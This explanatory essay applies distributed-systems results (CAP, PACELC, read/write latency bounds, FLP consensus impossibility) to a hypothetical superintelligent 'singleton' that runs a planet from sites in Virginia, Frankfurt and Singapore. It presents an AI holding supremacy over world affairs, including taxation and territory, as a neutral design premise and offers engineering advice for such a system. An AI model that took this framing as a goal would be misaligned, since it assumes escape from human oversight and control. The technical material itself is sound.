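# Consistency, availability and network partitions in a superintelligence spread across a planet

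## One AI, many sites: what its parts share and how far apart they are

A distributed system is a group of computers that do one job together by sending each other messages. Banks and cloud-storage companies run such systems, keeping copies of the same data on different continents so that a fire in one building doesn't permanently destroy any data. Messages take time and some never arrive. A computer that receives no messages from the others cannot determine whether they have crashed or a cable has broken. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved theorems about what such systems can and cannot guarantee.

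Those theorems don't depend on how clever the computers are. They would also hold for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, if it ran a planet from more than one place.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship would qualify, but the agency considered here is a single AI.

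Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not specify its internal structure. He wrote that it "need not be monolithic", and had written in an email seven years earlier that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind" (Bostrom 1998). He also counted a civilization with no central office as a singleton if its members had all come to accept fundamentally the same values. But control over taxes and land seems to require more than shared values, because two officials with the same values who are not in contact can still grant the same field to different farmers.

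### Why not one machine?

If an AI in a single building ran a planet by remote control, every question from the far side of the globe would take about a fifth of a second to answer, which is too slow for a fault on a power line. A single flood, power failure or missile could also disable the whole AI.

Heat is also a reason to spread the machine over many sites, though a weaker one. As a computer gets bigger, the heat it produces grows with its volume, which increases faster than the surface the heat escapes through. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the largest radius for a ball that cools only by radiating as R = 3σT⁴/P, where T is the highest temperature the material can stand, P is the heat produced per cubic metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With T at 3,600 kelvin, near the limit for ordinary matter, a ball that produces 100 watts per cubic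 centimetre can have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the limit is about 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant would allow a considerably larger machine, so heat makes a single enormous machine awkward but not impossible.

The AI would probably be divided into many sites. A site is a part of the AI at one location that can compute and act by itself. Each site keeps a replica, its own copy of data that other sites also hold. A replica is stale if it lacks updates already made elsewhere. Replicas are divergent if each has accepted updates the others lack. Divergence is worse than staleness because overwriting one divergent replica with another loses updates.

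A singleton may have to operate with parts that are stale and have diverged from one another. Whether those parts still serve one purpose or become several agents with a common ancestor depends on which kind of shared data has gone stale. Distance alone doesn't necessarily break up a superintelligence, though some people think it must.

### What the sites share

Four things need separating, because a bad copy of each does a different kind of harm.

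The goal specification sets what the AI is trying to achieve. It could be a text, a mathematical function or the trained weights of a neural network. It rarely changes, if ever. If nobody amends it elsewhere, a site's copy stays correct however long the site goes without messages.

Every site adds to the record of observations all day. Unlike orders, these entries do not compete with one another. If the Frankfurt site logs the height of the Rhine at noon, that reading remains true even if the Singapore site never receives it. A site with a stale log is still loyal, though it may decide badly because it lacks information.

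The current plan causes trouble when sites follow different versions of it. Suppose the old plan shut the northern port for repairs and the new one shuts the southern port. Either plan would work alone, but if one site follows the old plan and another follows the new one, they will close both ports.

The sites also share a record of how much remains of each limited resource. If a copy of this record is out of date, two sites can use the same unit, and no later message can restore it. The same problem arises with irreversible actions, because permission to do something once is a resource with only one unit.

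An AI whose sites disagree can still be one AI, because a site that missed the morning's observations still has the same goal. Unity of purpose requires goal coherence, in which all sites act for the same goal even when their information differs. This is a weaker condition than having identical data everywhere. It is less clear whether goal coherence is enough for control of a planet, because two sites with the same goal can still overspend the ledger.

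### Three sites and ninety units

An AI might have sites in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore that all hold the same goal text, observation log and current plan. Together the sites own 90 units of a scarce resource, such as doses of a drug that nobody can make more of this year. Any site can also order a particular irreversible act that must not happen more than once, such as adding a counter-agent to a city's water when one dose would neutralize a poison but two would be poisonous.

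At noon every ledger shows 90 units. Virginia hands out 60 and immediately tells the other sites. Even over a perfect optical fibre along the shortest path, the message takes 33 milliseconds to reach Frankfurt and 78 to reach Singapore. For those 78 milliseconds, Singapore's ledger shows 90 units when only 30 remain. If Singapore hands out 50 in that time, the AI has promised 110 units when it had only 90, even though no cable broke, no site malfunctioned and both sites had the same goal.

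### How long a message takes

The delays below include only the time a signal takes to travel the distance. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and roughly two thirds of that in glass fibre. Distances on Earth are shortest paths over the surface. Real cable routes are longer, sometimes by a lot. For example, the shortest path from Virginia to Singapore runs close to the North Pole, and cables do not follow it. The last column shows how many one-millisecond decisions a site could make between sending a question and receiving the reply. It assumes that signals travel through fibre on Earth and through a vacuum on the other links, and that the distant site replies instantly.

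| Link | Distance | One way in vacuum | One way in fibre | 1 ms decisions before a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia–Frankfurt | 6,550 km | 22 ms | 33 ms | about 65 |
| Frankfurt–Singapore | 10,260 km | 34 ms | 51 ms | about 100 |
| Virginia–Singapore | 15,520 km | 52 ms | 78 ms | about 155 |
| Opposite points on Earth (antipodes) | 20,000 km | 67 ms | 100 ms | 200 |
| Earth–Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | – | about 2,600 |
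| Earth–Mars, closest | 55 million km | 3 min | – | about 370,000 |
| Earth–Mars, farthest | 401 million km | 22 min | – | about 2.7 million |

Whether 100 milliseconds is long depends on what a site could have done in the meantime. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of the physical limits on very large computers, measured this with a ratio:

S = length / (speed × time)

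S is the number of steps one part of a system can take while a signal crosses the whole system. It equals the system's length divided by the speed of its signals, then divided by the time one basic step takes, such as a clock cycle. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at 100 metres a second, and its neurons cycle in about a millisecond, so its S is about 1. Sandberg put S for a 1999 microprocessor at between 0.001 and 0.01, so its parts spent little time waiting for each other's signals.

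He put S for the Internet at about 3, which looks low for a planet. He used a length of 1,000 kilometres and gave no cycle time, but the figure works if a cycle lasts about a millisecond. With the same cycle time and the full distance between antipodes, S is 67 in a vacuum and 100 in fibre. A site that needs an answer over fibre has to wait for two crossings, and it must either make each of 200 decisions without the reply or put it off until the reply comes.

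The faster an AI thinks, the more the distance between its parts slows it down. Sandberg estimated that a software mind running at human speed could stretch over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it, because a human mind acts as a whole only every few hundred milliseconds. Opposite points on the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart, so such a mind would fit on the planet. If it ran a thousand times faster, the limit would shrink to 30 kilometres, about the width of a large city. A planet is therefore too big for a superintelligence to act as one tightly synchronized mind only if it thinks faster than a human, as most people would expect it to.

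One option is to slow the whole system down. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a cycle of 0.04 seconds, or 25 steps a second, for a planet-sized system that keeps the ratio of signal delay to cycle time near 1. That figure assumes signals travel one way, straight through the globe at the speed of light. For sites on the surface that use fibre and wait for a reply, the cycle is 0.2 seconds. An AI that waited to hear from its farthest site before every step would therefore take five steps a second, while each site alone could take a thousand.

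Sandberg preferred a hierarchy. The brain's low levels handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower high levels step in when something needs correcting. He conjectured that a much larger mind could work the same way, with its top level running slowly and still experiencing itself as a unity. This is a persuasive account of delay, and a planetary AI would almost certainly have some such structure. It deals less well with the 90 units, because a slow supervisor would detect the overspending a second later, when it is too late to prevent. It also doesn't cover what happens when messages stop arriving altogether.

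### How often the links fail

A partition is a period in which messages between two groups of sites are lost, though the sites themselves may be working normally. How often partitions happen depends partly on how much is spent on cables.

By 2014 several operators and academics had published counts of network failures. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego examined five years of records from a network with more than 200 routers across California and found over 500 partitions that isolated some computers from the rest, or about two a week. Partitions caused by software faults lasted six minutes on average. Those caused by hardware faults had a median length of 32 minutes, but a few very long ones raised the average to 8.2 hours; one in twenty lasted 3.7 days or more. A team from the University of Toronto and Microsoft Research counted about 41 link failures a day in several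 Microsoft data centres. Spare equipment increased the traffic that got through by only 43% in the median case.

A short partition can cause a much longer outage. In December 2012 a failed update split the network of the code-hosting company GitHub for 90 seconds. Paired file servers lost contact with each other, and each server treated its partner as failed and sent it a command to shut down. The network delivered these commands once it recovered, so in some pairs both servers shut down, and repairs took five hours.

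All these figures are old, and much of the evidence from that period consists of engineers' anecdotes. Some of it conflicts with the figures, because engineers at large financial firms, which had spent heavily on their networks, reported that those networks almost never partitioned. A singleton could presumably outspend a bank. Cables between continents are a better guide to what money can buy, because the largest technology companies already pay for the best routes they can get.

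Late on 5 September 2025, four cable systems in the Red Sea failed. *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025), by the network-monitoring company Kentik, dated the main break to just after 22:30 UTC. Microsoft's public notice gave a time about seven hours later, which Kentik could not match to anything in its measurements. A ship dragging its anchor probably caused the failures. Such accidents cause roughly 30% of the world's cable faults each year.

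Most traffic still got through by other routes. Hicks, in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*, found that traffic between Amazon's cloud and Europe took 100 to 200 milliseconds longer but lost almost no data. The shortest possible round trip between Frankfurt and Singapore is about 100 milliseconds. Close to the break, where routes pass through the Saudi port of Jeddah, Hicks measured data loss as well as delay. Kentik found that the link between Amazon's sites in Mumbai and Frankfurt stayed slow for days, and that traffic from two large carriers into an Emirati provider dropped to zero. In Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025), the monitoring group NetBlocks listed India and Pakistan among the countries with degraded connections.

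This was mostly a slowdown, not a partition, which supports the optimists. But the spare routes they rely on tend to lie close together. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) lists eleven pairs of cables in which a single physical event damaged both cables in 2024. Off Côte d'Ivoire, where the routes of four systems converge, all four failed almost at once, probably because of an underwater rock slide. In South Africa, two cables broke together near the stretch of coast where both come ashore. Because nearby cables can fail together, an engineer who multiplies their individual chances of failure will greatly underestimate the chance of losing both.

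Repairs are also slow. *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Aben and Vaquero Ortiz, 2025) includes a timeline for the winter of 2024–25, in which damaged cables returned to service after 10 to 33 days. If a second accident happens in that time, there are fewer routes left to carry traffic.

Complete cut-offs do happen, mostly in places with few cables or where governments shut down the Internet. Cloudflare's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026) counted over 180 Internet disruptions in 2025, some of them brief and partial. In November 2025 a cut cable took the Haitian provider Digicel entirely offline for six hours. According to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026), Iran reconnected to the global network in the second quarter of 2026 after an 88-day blackout imposed by its government.

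A singleton would have no government above it to order a blackout, so outage counts that include government shutdowns probably overstate its risk of partition. But they may understate the risk from attacks, because an AI that ran the planet would be an obvious target. An attacker would aim for the places where cables meet. Drone strikes damaged Amazon's cloud infrastructure in the Middle East in the months before Cloudflare's report, and the damage was still disrupting service when the report came out. If a site that made one decision per millisecond were cut off for 88 days, it would make about 7.6 billion decisions on its own.

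## The CAP theorem: why a cut-off site must either wait or risk being wrong

People and machines near a cut-off site keep asking it for decisions, so the site needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach the others. In his keynote talk *Towards Robust Distributed Systems*, Brewer (2000) named three desirable properties: consistency, availability and tolerance to network partitions. He stated as a theorem that a system with shared data can have "at most two of these properties", so no rule could give engineers all three. The claim is called CAP, after the properties' initials.

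Brewer's slides contained no proof or exact definitions. Two years later, Gilbert and Lynch (2002) supplied both in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They studied the simplest kind of shared data, a single value that any site can read or overwrite. In a planetary AI, that value could be the current plan.

### What the three words mean

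Gilbert and Lynch define consistency as linearizability, which means that all reads and writes must fit into one order in which each seems to happen at a single instant. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value of that write or of a later one. The sites may keep any number of copies of the data, but their answers must look as if a single computer had handled the requests one at a time.

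Availability means that every request to a working site eventually gets a response. There is no time limit, so an answer after a week would count. But the response must be a correct value, however badly the network is failing. If Singapore replies only that the plan may have changed since it last heard, that doesn't count, even if the person asking finds it useful.

A system tolerates partitions if it stays consistent and available no matter how many messages the network loses. Gilbert and Lynch count even one lost message as a partition, which separates two sites only at the instant of the loss. Brewer originally required a response to almost all requests. Gilbert and Lynch required a response to every request for simplicity, and noted that the weaker requirement leads to the same result.

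### A new plan in Virginia, an old plan in Singapore

Suppose the current plan is to shut the northern port for repairs, and Virginia decides to shut the southern port instead. Gilbert and Lynch began with an asynchronous network, which has no clocks. A site in this kind of network can act only on the messages it has received and its own calculations.

They argued by contradiction, assuming that a program for the sites could be both consistent and available even when the network loses messages. For example, Virginia and Frankfurt could be in one group and Singapore in the other, with every message between the groups lost.

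1. Virginia overwrites the old plan with the new one. No other request arrives anywhere. Because the program is available, the write finishes, although Singapore has heard nothing about it.
2. Now take a separate run of the same program, in which Virginia never changes the plan. Somebody asks Singapore for the current plan, and again no message crosses between the groups. Because the program is available, Singapore answers. The answer must be "northern port", since nobody has written anything else.
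3. Join the two runs, so that Virginia writes the new plan and Singapore receives the question after the write has finished. Singapore has received exactly the same messages from the other group as in step 2, namely none. It therefore behaves as it did there and answers "northern port".
4. The read began after the write had finished, so a consistent program would have answered "southern port". The program isn't consistent after all, which contradicts the assumption.

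Extra sites don't help, because the argument works for any division of the sites into two groups.

Extra intelligence doesn't help either. A superintelligent site in Singapore might see a storm heading for the southern port and work out that Virginia has probably changed the plan. It might be right nearly every time, but a guarantee has to cover every case. In a later review, *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch restated the proof in a way that shows why inference can't provide that guarantee. The cut-off server has to distinguish a history in which the other side wrote one value from a history in which it wrote another, but the two look the same to it however long it waits. Singapore could be certain of the new plan only if the plan followed entirely from information it already had, in which case Virginia's message would have told it nothing new.

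The theorem does not apply to some data. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns pi to 100 decimal places. Every server can answer without consulting another. The same would be true of a goal text that nobody ever amends.

Some papers from 2026 borrow the theorem's three-way form to describe trade-offs in language models. The theorem is about messages lost between copies of data, so it neither supports nor undermines their claims.

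### Lost or merely late

On an asynchronous network, where sites have no clocks, a program that always answers cannot guarantee consistency even in runs where no messages are lost (Gilbert and Lynch, Corollary 1.1). Allowing wrong answers during a partition is therefore not enough to guarantee correct ones the rest of the time.

The proof starts with a run in which Singapore gives a wrong answer because Virginia's message hasn't arrived. It stops the run just after that answer, say at noon, and then has the network deliver everything it was holding, so that Virginia's message reaches Singapore at five past. The network lost no messages in the completed run, but Singapore still answered wrongly, because at noon it couldn't tell a late message from a lost one.

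Real computers have clocks, so Gilbert and Lynch also considered a model in which each site has a timer. The timers all run at the same rate, though they may show different times. A message either arrives within a known time, t_msg, or never arrives. A site processes each message it receives within a known time, t_local.

Theorem 2 is that consistency and availability are still incompatible if the network can lose messages. The proof is nearly the same as before, except that Singapore's run now begins with a silence at least as long as Virginia's write. Singapore's timer runs the same way during that silence whether Virginia is writing or idle, so when the question comes, Singapore again answers with the old plan.

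Timers overturn Corollary 1.1. Suppose Virginia holds the official copy of the plan. When Singapore receives a request for the plan, it queries Virginia and waits for 2 × t_msg + t_local, the longest that a query, its processing and a reply can take. If a reply arrives, Singapore passes it on. If none arrives in that time, the network must have lost a message, and Singapore can return the last plan it received. Such a system gives stale answers only when the network has lost a message, and Singapore can identify which of its answers may be stale.

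Across a planet, these waits are long by a computer's standards. Light in fibre takes 78 milliseconds to travel between Virginia and Singapore, so Singapore would have to wait at least 156 milliseconds, plus processing time, before giving up. t_msg has to cover the slowest route a message might take, so if a detour can add 100 milliseconds each way, the wait grows to 356 milliseconds plus processing time. A site on Mars, when the planets are farthest apart, would need about 45 minutes to tell that it had lost contact with Earth.

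The model also assumes a firm limit on message delay. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, points out that the Internet doesn't guarantee one. A singleton that owned its network could impose a limit by treating any slower message as lost. A tight limit would lead it to declare many partitions that weren't there, while a loose one would make each site wait longer before acting.

Gilbert and Lynch also described how such a system catches up after the repair. The central site numbers each new value and keeps resending it until every site has acknowledged it. Once the network has gone longer than some fixed time t without losing a message, any later read reflects all the writes that finished before that interval began. They called this Delayed-t consistency. It limits how long Singapore can stay out of date after someone repairs the cable, though the repair can take weeks.

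### Why "pick two of three" misleads

In his slides, Brewer sorted existing systems by the property they gave up. Single-site databases gave up tolerance to partitions, and web caches gave up consistency. Databases that follow the majority gave up availability, because they stop serving the smaller side of a split. Many engineers took this to mean that a designer can pick any two of the three properties.

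Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, objects that the three properties shouldn't be treated alike. Partitions happen whether or not a designer has planned for them. A system whose designer ignored them will lose consistency or availability as soon as one occurs, unless the whole system is in one place. That exception wouldn't apply to an AI that had spread itself out to survive floods and missiles.

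While the links are working, the theorem allows a system to be both consistent and available. If partitions cut off the Singapore site for a total of ten hours a year, then for about 0.1% of the time it would have to choose between waiting and risking being wrong. When the site knows it can reach the others, the possibility of a future partition is no reason to act on old data.

During a partition, a system can choose to wait for some kinds of data and risk being wrong for others. In an online shop, as Gilbert and Lynch observe, a shopping cart can respond at once and occasionally lose an item, but the billing record has to be right. The choice can also vary between operations on the same data, so a shop can answer queries from an old copy while it holds back purchases. A cut-off Singapore site could keep logging tide heights while refusing to hand out any of the scarce drug.

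The accuracy an operation needs can also change from hour to hour. Gilbert and Lynch take an airline reservation example from Haifeng Yu and Amin Vahdat. When most of the seats are empty, a booking system can safely sell from slightly old data, because a few unreported bookings won't fill the plane. It needs accurate figures to sell the last seats. By the same reasoning, a slightly old ledger that shows 90 units is a fair basis for handing out one unit but not 50.

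Choosing operation by operation can go wrong, though, because the rule for reads can block writes. Suppose the designers let every site read the plan from its own copy at any time, and also insist that no read may be stale. Then Virginia can't finish changing the plan until every copy has changed. If a partition cuts off Singapore, no site can update the plan. To avoid that, the designers have to let Singapore's reads go stale or stop Singapore from reading the plan.

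In his slides, Brewer described the choice as a spectrum, with two measures. Yield is the fraction of requests that get an answer. Harvest is the fraction of the complete data that the answer reflects. If one of a hundred equally busy weather stations drops out of contact, a forecast based on the other 99 has a harvest of 99%, and a site can still answer every request. Harvest works well for observations, where losing some data usually makes the answer only a little worse. It is much less useful for a plan, because a site that has received 99% of the plan may be missing the line that specifies which port to shut.

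### What distance costs when every cable works

Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, argued in 2012 that many real systems give up consistency even when there is no partition, in order to respond faster. He summed this up as PACELC, pronounced "pass-elk": if there is a **P**artition, choose between **A**vailability and **C**onsistency; **E**lse, choose between **L**atency (the time a request takes) and **C**onsistency.

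For a singleton, latency is a harder problem than partitions. More cables would make partitions rarer but wouldn't reduce latency much, because no cable can carry a signal faster than light.

Richard Lipton and Jonathan Sandberg (a different Sandberg from the one who studied planet-sized computers) found how much of this delay a consistent system has to pay. Their answer was

r + w ≥ d

where r is the longest time a read takes, w is the longest time a write takes, and d is the shortest time a message needs between the sites. The designer can make reads fast or writes fast, but the two together always cost at least one crossing.

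Suppose both ports are open, and each site marks one port as shut and then checks whether the other is still open. Virginia marks the northern port at the same moment that Singapore marks the southern. If a write and a read together take less than the 78 milliseconds a message needs to travel between the sites, both sites finish before either has heard from the other. Each reads that the other port is open, and both ports close. This couldn't happen on a single shared copy, because one mark would have come first and the site that made the second would have seen it when it checked. So a system that behaves like a single copy has to spend at least 78 milliseconds on the write and the read together.

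Golab proved the inequality differently, using one value and two operations that overlap in time. Suppose Singapore reads the plan while Virginia is changing it.

If Singapore gets the new plan, a message must have travelled from Virginia to Singapore between the start of the write and the end of the read. Otherwise the read could have finished before the write began, with no difference at either site, and Singapore would have read a plan that nobody had written yet. If Singapore gets the old plan, a message must have gone the other way between the start of the read and the end of the write. Otherwise the write could have finished before the read began, and Singapore's answer would have been stale. Either way a message has to cross, and because the read and the write overlap, their combined length is at least the crossing time.

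Hagit Attiya and Jennifer Welch showed that a system can reach this minimum if the delay is constant and every site has a timer. Suppose every message took exactly 78 milliseconds. Virginia would broadcast the new plan, wait 78 milliseconds and then change its own copy, and the other sites would change theirs when the message arrived. All the copies would change at the same instant, so every site could read its own copy without waiting. With the real distances, Frankfurt would receive the message after 33 milliseconds and have to hold it for another 45.

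This scheme doesn't check that the message arrived. If the network lost it, Virginia would switch to the new plan on time and Singapore would keep following the old one, with no warning to either. Practical systems require an acknowledgement, which Golab notes at least doubles the minimum.

The table shows what that means for the three sites and for more distant ones. It assumes that signals travel through fibre on Earth and through a vacuum elsewhere, and that processing takes no time. The last column also assumes that each change to the shared data depends on the one before, so no change can start until the previous one has been acknowledged.

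| Link | Read time plus write time, at least | Write with acknowledgement | Dependent changes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia–Frankfurt | 33 ms | 65 ms | about 15 a second |
| Frankfurt–Singapore | 51 ms | 103 ms | about 10 a second |
| Virginia–Singapore | 78 ms | 155 ms | about 6 a second |
| Antipodes | 100 ms | 200 ms | 5 a second |
| Earth–Moon | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | about 23 a minute |
| Earth–Mars, closest | 3 min | 6 min | about 10 an hour |
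| Earth–Mars, farthest | 22 min | 45 min | about 32 a day |

A site that makes a thousand decisions a second could therefore commit only about six of them a second to a plan it shares with the far side of the Earth. A site on Mars could make only a few dozen changes a day to a plan shared with Earth when the planets are far apart. These limits apply even when nothing has failed.

Attiya and Welch also proved that unpredictable delay limits the speed of a linearizable system. If u is the difference between the longest and shortest message delays, the system can't guarantee writes faster than u/2 or reads faster than u/4. Marios Mavronicolas and Dan Roth later raised the bound for reads to u/2. Roughly, a site has to wait for part of u because it can't be sure what order things happened in elsewhere. If a message from Frankfurt to Singapore normally takes 51 milliseconds but may take an extra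 100 when a cable fails, u is 100 milliseconds, and the system can't guarantee reads or writes faster than 50.

A singleton could reduce u by building a network with very regular delays. It could not reduce d much without moving the sites closer together.

These limits apply only to data that has to look like a single copy. In *PRAM*, Sandberg and Lipton (1988) described a shared memory that is faster because it can become inconsistent, and argued that standard programming techniques can avoid the ill effects. How far that holds for each kind of data an AI keeps depends on how the sites use it.

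### Waiting can count as answering

Kleppmann thinks engineers should stop using CAP to reason about systems because its definitions are either vague or odd. He doesn't dispute the underlying trade-off, which he traces back to research from the 1970s.

Availability is the most misleading of the theorem's terms. Most engineers use it to mean the share of requests that succeed, measured while a service is running. Gilbert and Lynch define it as a property that a program either has or lacks, and they apply it only to sites that have not failed. A program could therefore satisfy the definition by making every site shut itself down, since no working site would be left that had to answer. It could also shut down only the sites on the smaller side of a partition. That might be a sensible precaution in a planetary AI, but the people who depend on Singapore's pumps would not consider the system available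 if their site shut down.

Kleppmann's more serious point is that the proof of Theorem 1 works only if a partition can last forever. Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability requires an answer eventually, but sets no deadline. If every partition ends, Virginia can start its write, wait until the cable is repaired, and then finish. It meets the definition and stays consistent. Step 1 of the proof, in which the write finishes without any message reaching Singapore, no longer follows.

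Allowing partitions to last forever makes the theorem true but less informative. If no message ever gets through, even eventual consistency, which requires only that replicas end up equal, is impossible. CAP is usually taken to show that systems with weaker consistency can do something that systems with stronger consistency can't, but in this form it doesn't show that.

Kleppmann therefore offers a repaired version, which assumes that networks may lose messages forever and that every operation must still finish. Under these assumptions, no program can guarantee linearizability, even in runs where every message is eventually delivered, but a program can guarantee eventual consistency in those runs. He regards this as the real content of CAP and doesn't find it very interesting.

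His criticism of the definitions is right, but it doesn't solve the problem for a singleton. Under the original wording, an AI that took 88 days to decide whether to open a floodgate would count as available. Adding a deadline restores the original argument. If Virginia and Singapore must each respond within a second, and the partition lasts longer than both operations, steps 1 to 4 apply as before, even if someone repairs the cable the following week.

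Kleppmann proposes defining availability as the proportion of requests that finish within a set time, such as 500 milliseconds, and asking how network delay affects the time an operation takes. In this approach, a partition is a period in which that delay grows very large.

On this account, linearizable reads and writes both slow down as the delay between sites grows. If the sites only have to agree on one order of events, which needn't match their real times, either reads or writes can be instant, but not both. An even weaker guarantee, that no site sees an effect before its cause, allows both to be instant.

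This describes the Red Sea failures of September 2025 better than CAP does. Most routes only slowed down, which the theorem doesn't cover, but any program that waited for distant replies slowed down too.

In a linearizable system that spans the Earth and the Moon, a read and a write must together take at least 1.3 seconds, so one of them must take more than 600 milliseconds. If each operation must finish within 500 milliseconds, the system is never fully available, even with a perfect link.

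A partition can also affect sites unequally. A program that waits for replies from a majority of copies needs only the nearest majority. If the copies are in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, Virginia needs only itself and Frankfurt, so it would run at the same speed if Singapore were cut off. Singapore would have to wait until the partition ended.

*Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) extends this idea with the CAL theorem, which replaces tolerance to partitions with tolerance to latency. The CAL theorem relates inconsistency, unavailability and latency numerically, and includes the original CAP theorem as a special case.

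### Asking a site that is still connected

In *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities* (2024), Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on databases at Amazon Web Services, grants that the theorem is true but argues that hardly anyone who builds cloud services needs it. In his example, seven customers use a system that keeps several copies of its data. A partition leaves six customers on the side with most of the copies, where the system can stay consistent and responsive. The seventh, on the other side, can read old data but can't change anything.

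This system is unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition, because one working server can't give a correct answer. Brooker would call it available, and he would have routing equipment send the seventh customer's request to a data centre on the larger side, without the customer noticing. This can be done because the break is between the company's data centres, and the customer's own Internet connection is usually fine.

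An earlier definition by Brewer and his colleague Armando Fox supports this view. They called data highly available if a user can always reach *some* copy. Most cloud customers can, and Brooker's argument seems correct for websites.

Part of it carries over to a planetary AI. Suppose the Singapore site controls a flood barrier and loses its links to Virginia and Frankfurt. If the barrier has its own satellite connection, Frankfurt can take over. The barrier is then like Brooker's seventh customer, and Singapore is one of several sites that could serve it. A singleton would be wise to give important machinery more than one way to reach a controlling site.

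But if a whole region loses contact, the barrier is cut off too, and no router can redirect its requests across the break. The Singapore site may then be the only part of the AI that can operate the barrier, and the current plan may be on the other side. Brooker excludes cases where the partition cuts off the customers themselves, and he accepts that the theorem matters for mobile phones, environmental sensors and other equipment that is only sometimes connected. Designers of such equipment have to choose between accepting changes that they will need to merge later and refusing changes until contact returns.

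A cut-off site that runs machinery is in the same position as those devices, with much more at stake. In the Digicel outage and the Iranian blackout, routers had nowhere to send the traffic. So rerouting should work for most faults in well-connected places, but it will fail where a region has few links or an attacker has cut all of them.

Refusing also has different consequences for a site that controls machinery than for a database. If a bank's website refuses a transfer during an outage, the money stays where it is, but if the Singapore site declines to decide about the barrier, the water keeps rising. The barrier stays open or shut, just as if the site had decided to leave it alone. Waiting for the current plan is therefore safe only if someone has made the machinery's resting state safe beforehand.

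Keeping data near the machinery can reduce the problem. Gilbert and Lynch suggest that a service like Craigslist, which carries local advertisements, could store Californian data on the west coast and New York's on the east. Users would then depend on a nearby data centre, so a break between the coasts would do them little harm. Gilbert and Lynch extend the idea to a hierarchy in which the lower levels cover smaller areas with better links. Several sites around Singapore could hold the authoritative record of Singapore's barriers and stay consistent with each other through a break in the ocean cables. This does not help with data that is global by nature, such as the total stock of a drug that any continent may need.

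Even a good connection and a consistent copy don't stop the AI from promising more of a stock like that than it has. Brooker complains that linearizability is too narrow a standard because it concerns one object at a time, and a related problem arises with the 90 units. Suppose the ledger is a perfectly linearizable value and no message goes missing. Virginia reads 90, and then Singapore reads 90. Virginia hands out 60 and writes 30. Singapore hands out 50 and writes 40. Every read returned the latest completed write, as linearizability requires, but the AI has still promised 110 units. To prevent this, the sites have to agree on which handout comes first before either goes ahead. Reaching that agreement is the consensus problem, which Gilbert and Lynch note is provably harder than sharing a value that everyone can read and overwrite.

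## Agreeing on one decision: consensus, majorities and leaders

To stop Virginia and Singapore from both drawing on the same stock of the drug, the sites could keep one numbered list of handouts that all of them follow. Virginia proposes "60 units for Virginia" as entry 1, and Singapore proposes "50 units for Singapore", also as entry 1. If every site accepts Virginia's proposal, every site can work out that 30 units remain, and Singapore's request fails when it comes up as entry 2. In this design, called a replicated state machine, every copy starts in the same state and applies the same commands in the same order, so the copies stay identical.

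Each entry in the list needs consensus. As Gilbert and Lynch define the problem, every site starts with a value of its own and must output one, under three conditions:

- **Agreement:** all sites output the same value.
- **Validity:** the output is a value that some site started with.
- **Termination:** every site eventually outputs a value. (If sites can crash, this applies only to those that keep working.)

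Sites can easily meet any two of the three requirements for consensus, which are to agree, to choose a value that one of them proposed, and to finish. Sites that always output "do nothing" agree and finish, but they ignore the proposals. If each site outputs its own proposal, they all finish with proposed values but probably disagree. Sites that wait forever never disagree or choose a value that nobody proposed, but they never finish.

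### A schedule that never decides

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved that no program can guarantee all three conditions for consensus on a network without clocks if even one site might crash: every working site reaches a decision, they all reach the same one, and some site proposed it. A journal published the proof in 1985, and computer scientists call the result FLP after the authors' initials.

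The theorem assumes a network that delivers every message exactly once and undamaged, though after any delay and in any order. At most one site fails, and it fails by stopping, so the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is running slowly. The programs are deterministic, which means that a site in a given state that receives a given message always does the same thing. Each site may have infinitely many internal states, so the theorem covers sites of any intelligence. It holds even if only *some* site must eventually decide, which is less than full consensus requires.

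The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Suppose three sites must choose which of two ports to shut. A situation is open (originally "bivalent") if the sites could still end up with either port, depending on delays and crashes. It is settled (originally "univalent") if only one result is possible, even if no site has worked out which.

The argument begins by showing that some starting situation is open. These four starts list what Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore propose, in that order:

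1. north, north, north
2. south, north, north
3. south, south, north
4. south, south, south

By validity, start 1 must end in "north" and start 4 in "south". If every start were settled, somewhere in the list a start settled for north would be next to one settled for south. These might be starts 2 and 3, which differ only in Frankfurt's proposal. If Frankfurt crashes before it sends anything, Virginia and Singapore must still reach a decision, because the program tolerates one crash. They receive the same messages in both cases, so they choose the same port. Then either start 2 can end in "south" or start 3 can end in "north", so one of them is open, not settled.

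The harder part is to show that, from an open situation, the network can always deliver a given waiting message at a moment that keeps the situation open. Suppose instead that a message m, addressed to Frankfurt, settles the matter no matter when it arrives. Both results are still possible, so m must settle it for north at some moments and for south at others. There must then be a single step such that m settles the matter one way (say, north) if it arrives just before that step and the other way (south) if it arrives just after.

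If the step happens at another site, such as Singapore, the order of the two events doesn't matter, because neither affects the other. Both orders lead to the same situation, which can't be settled for both north and south.

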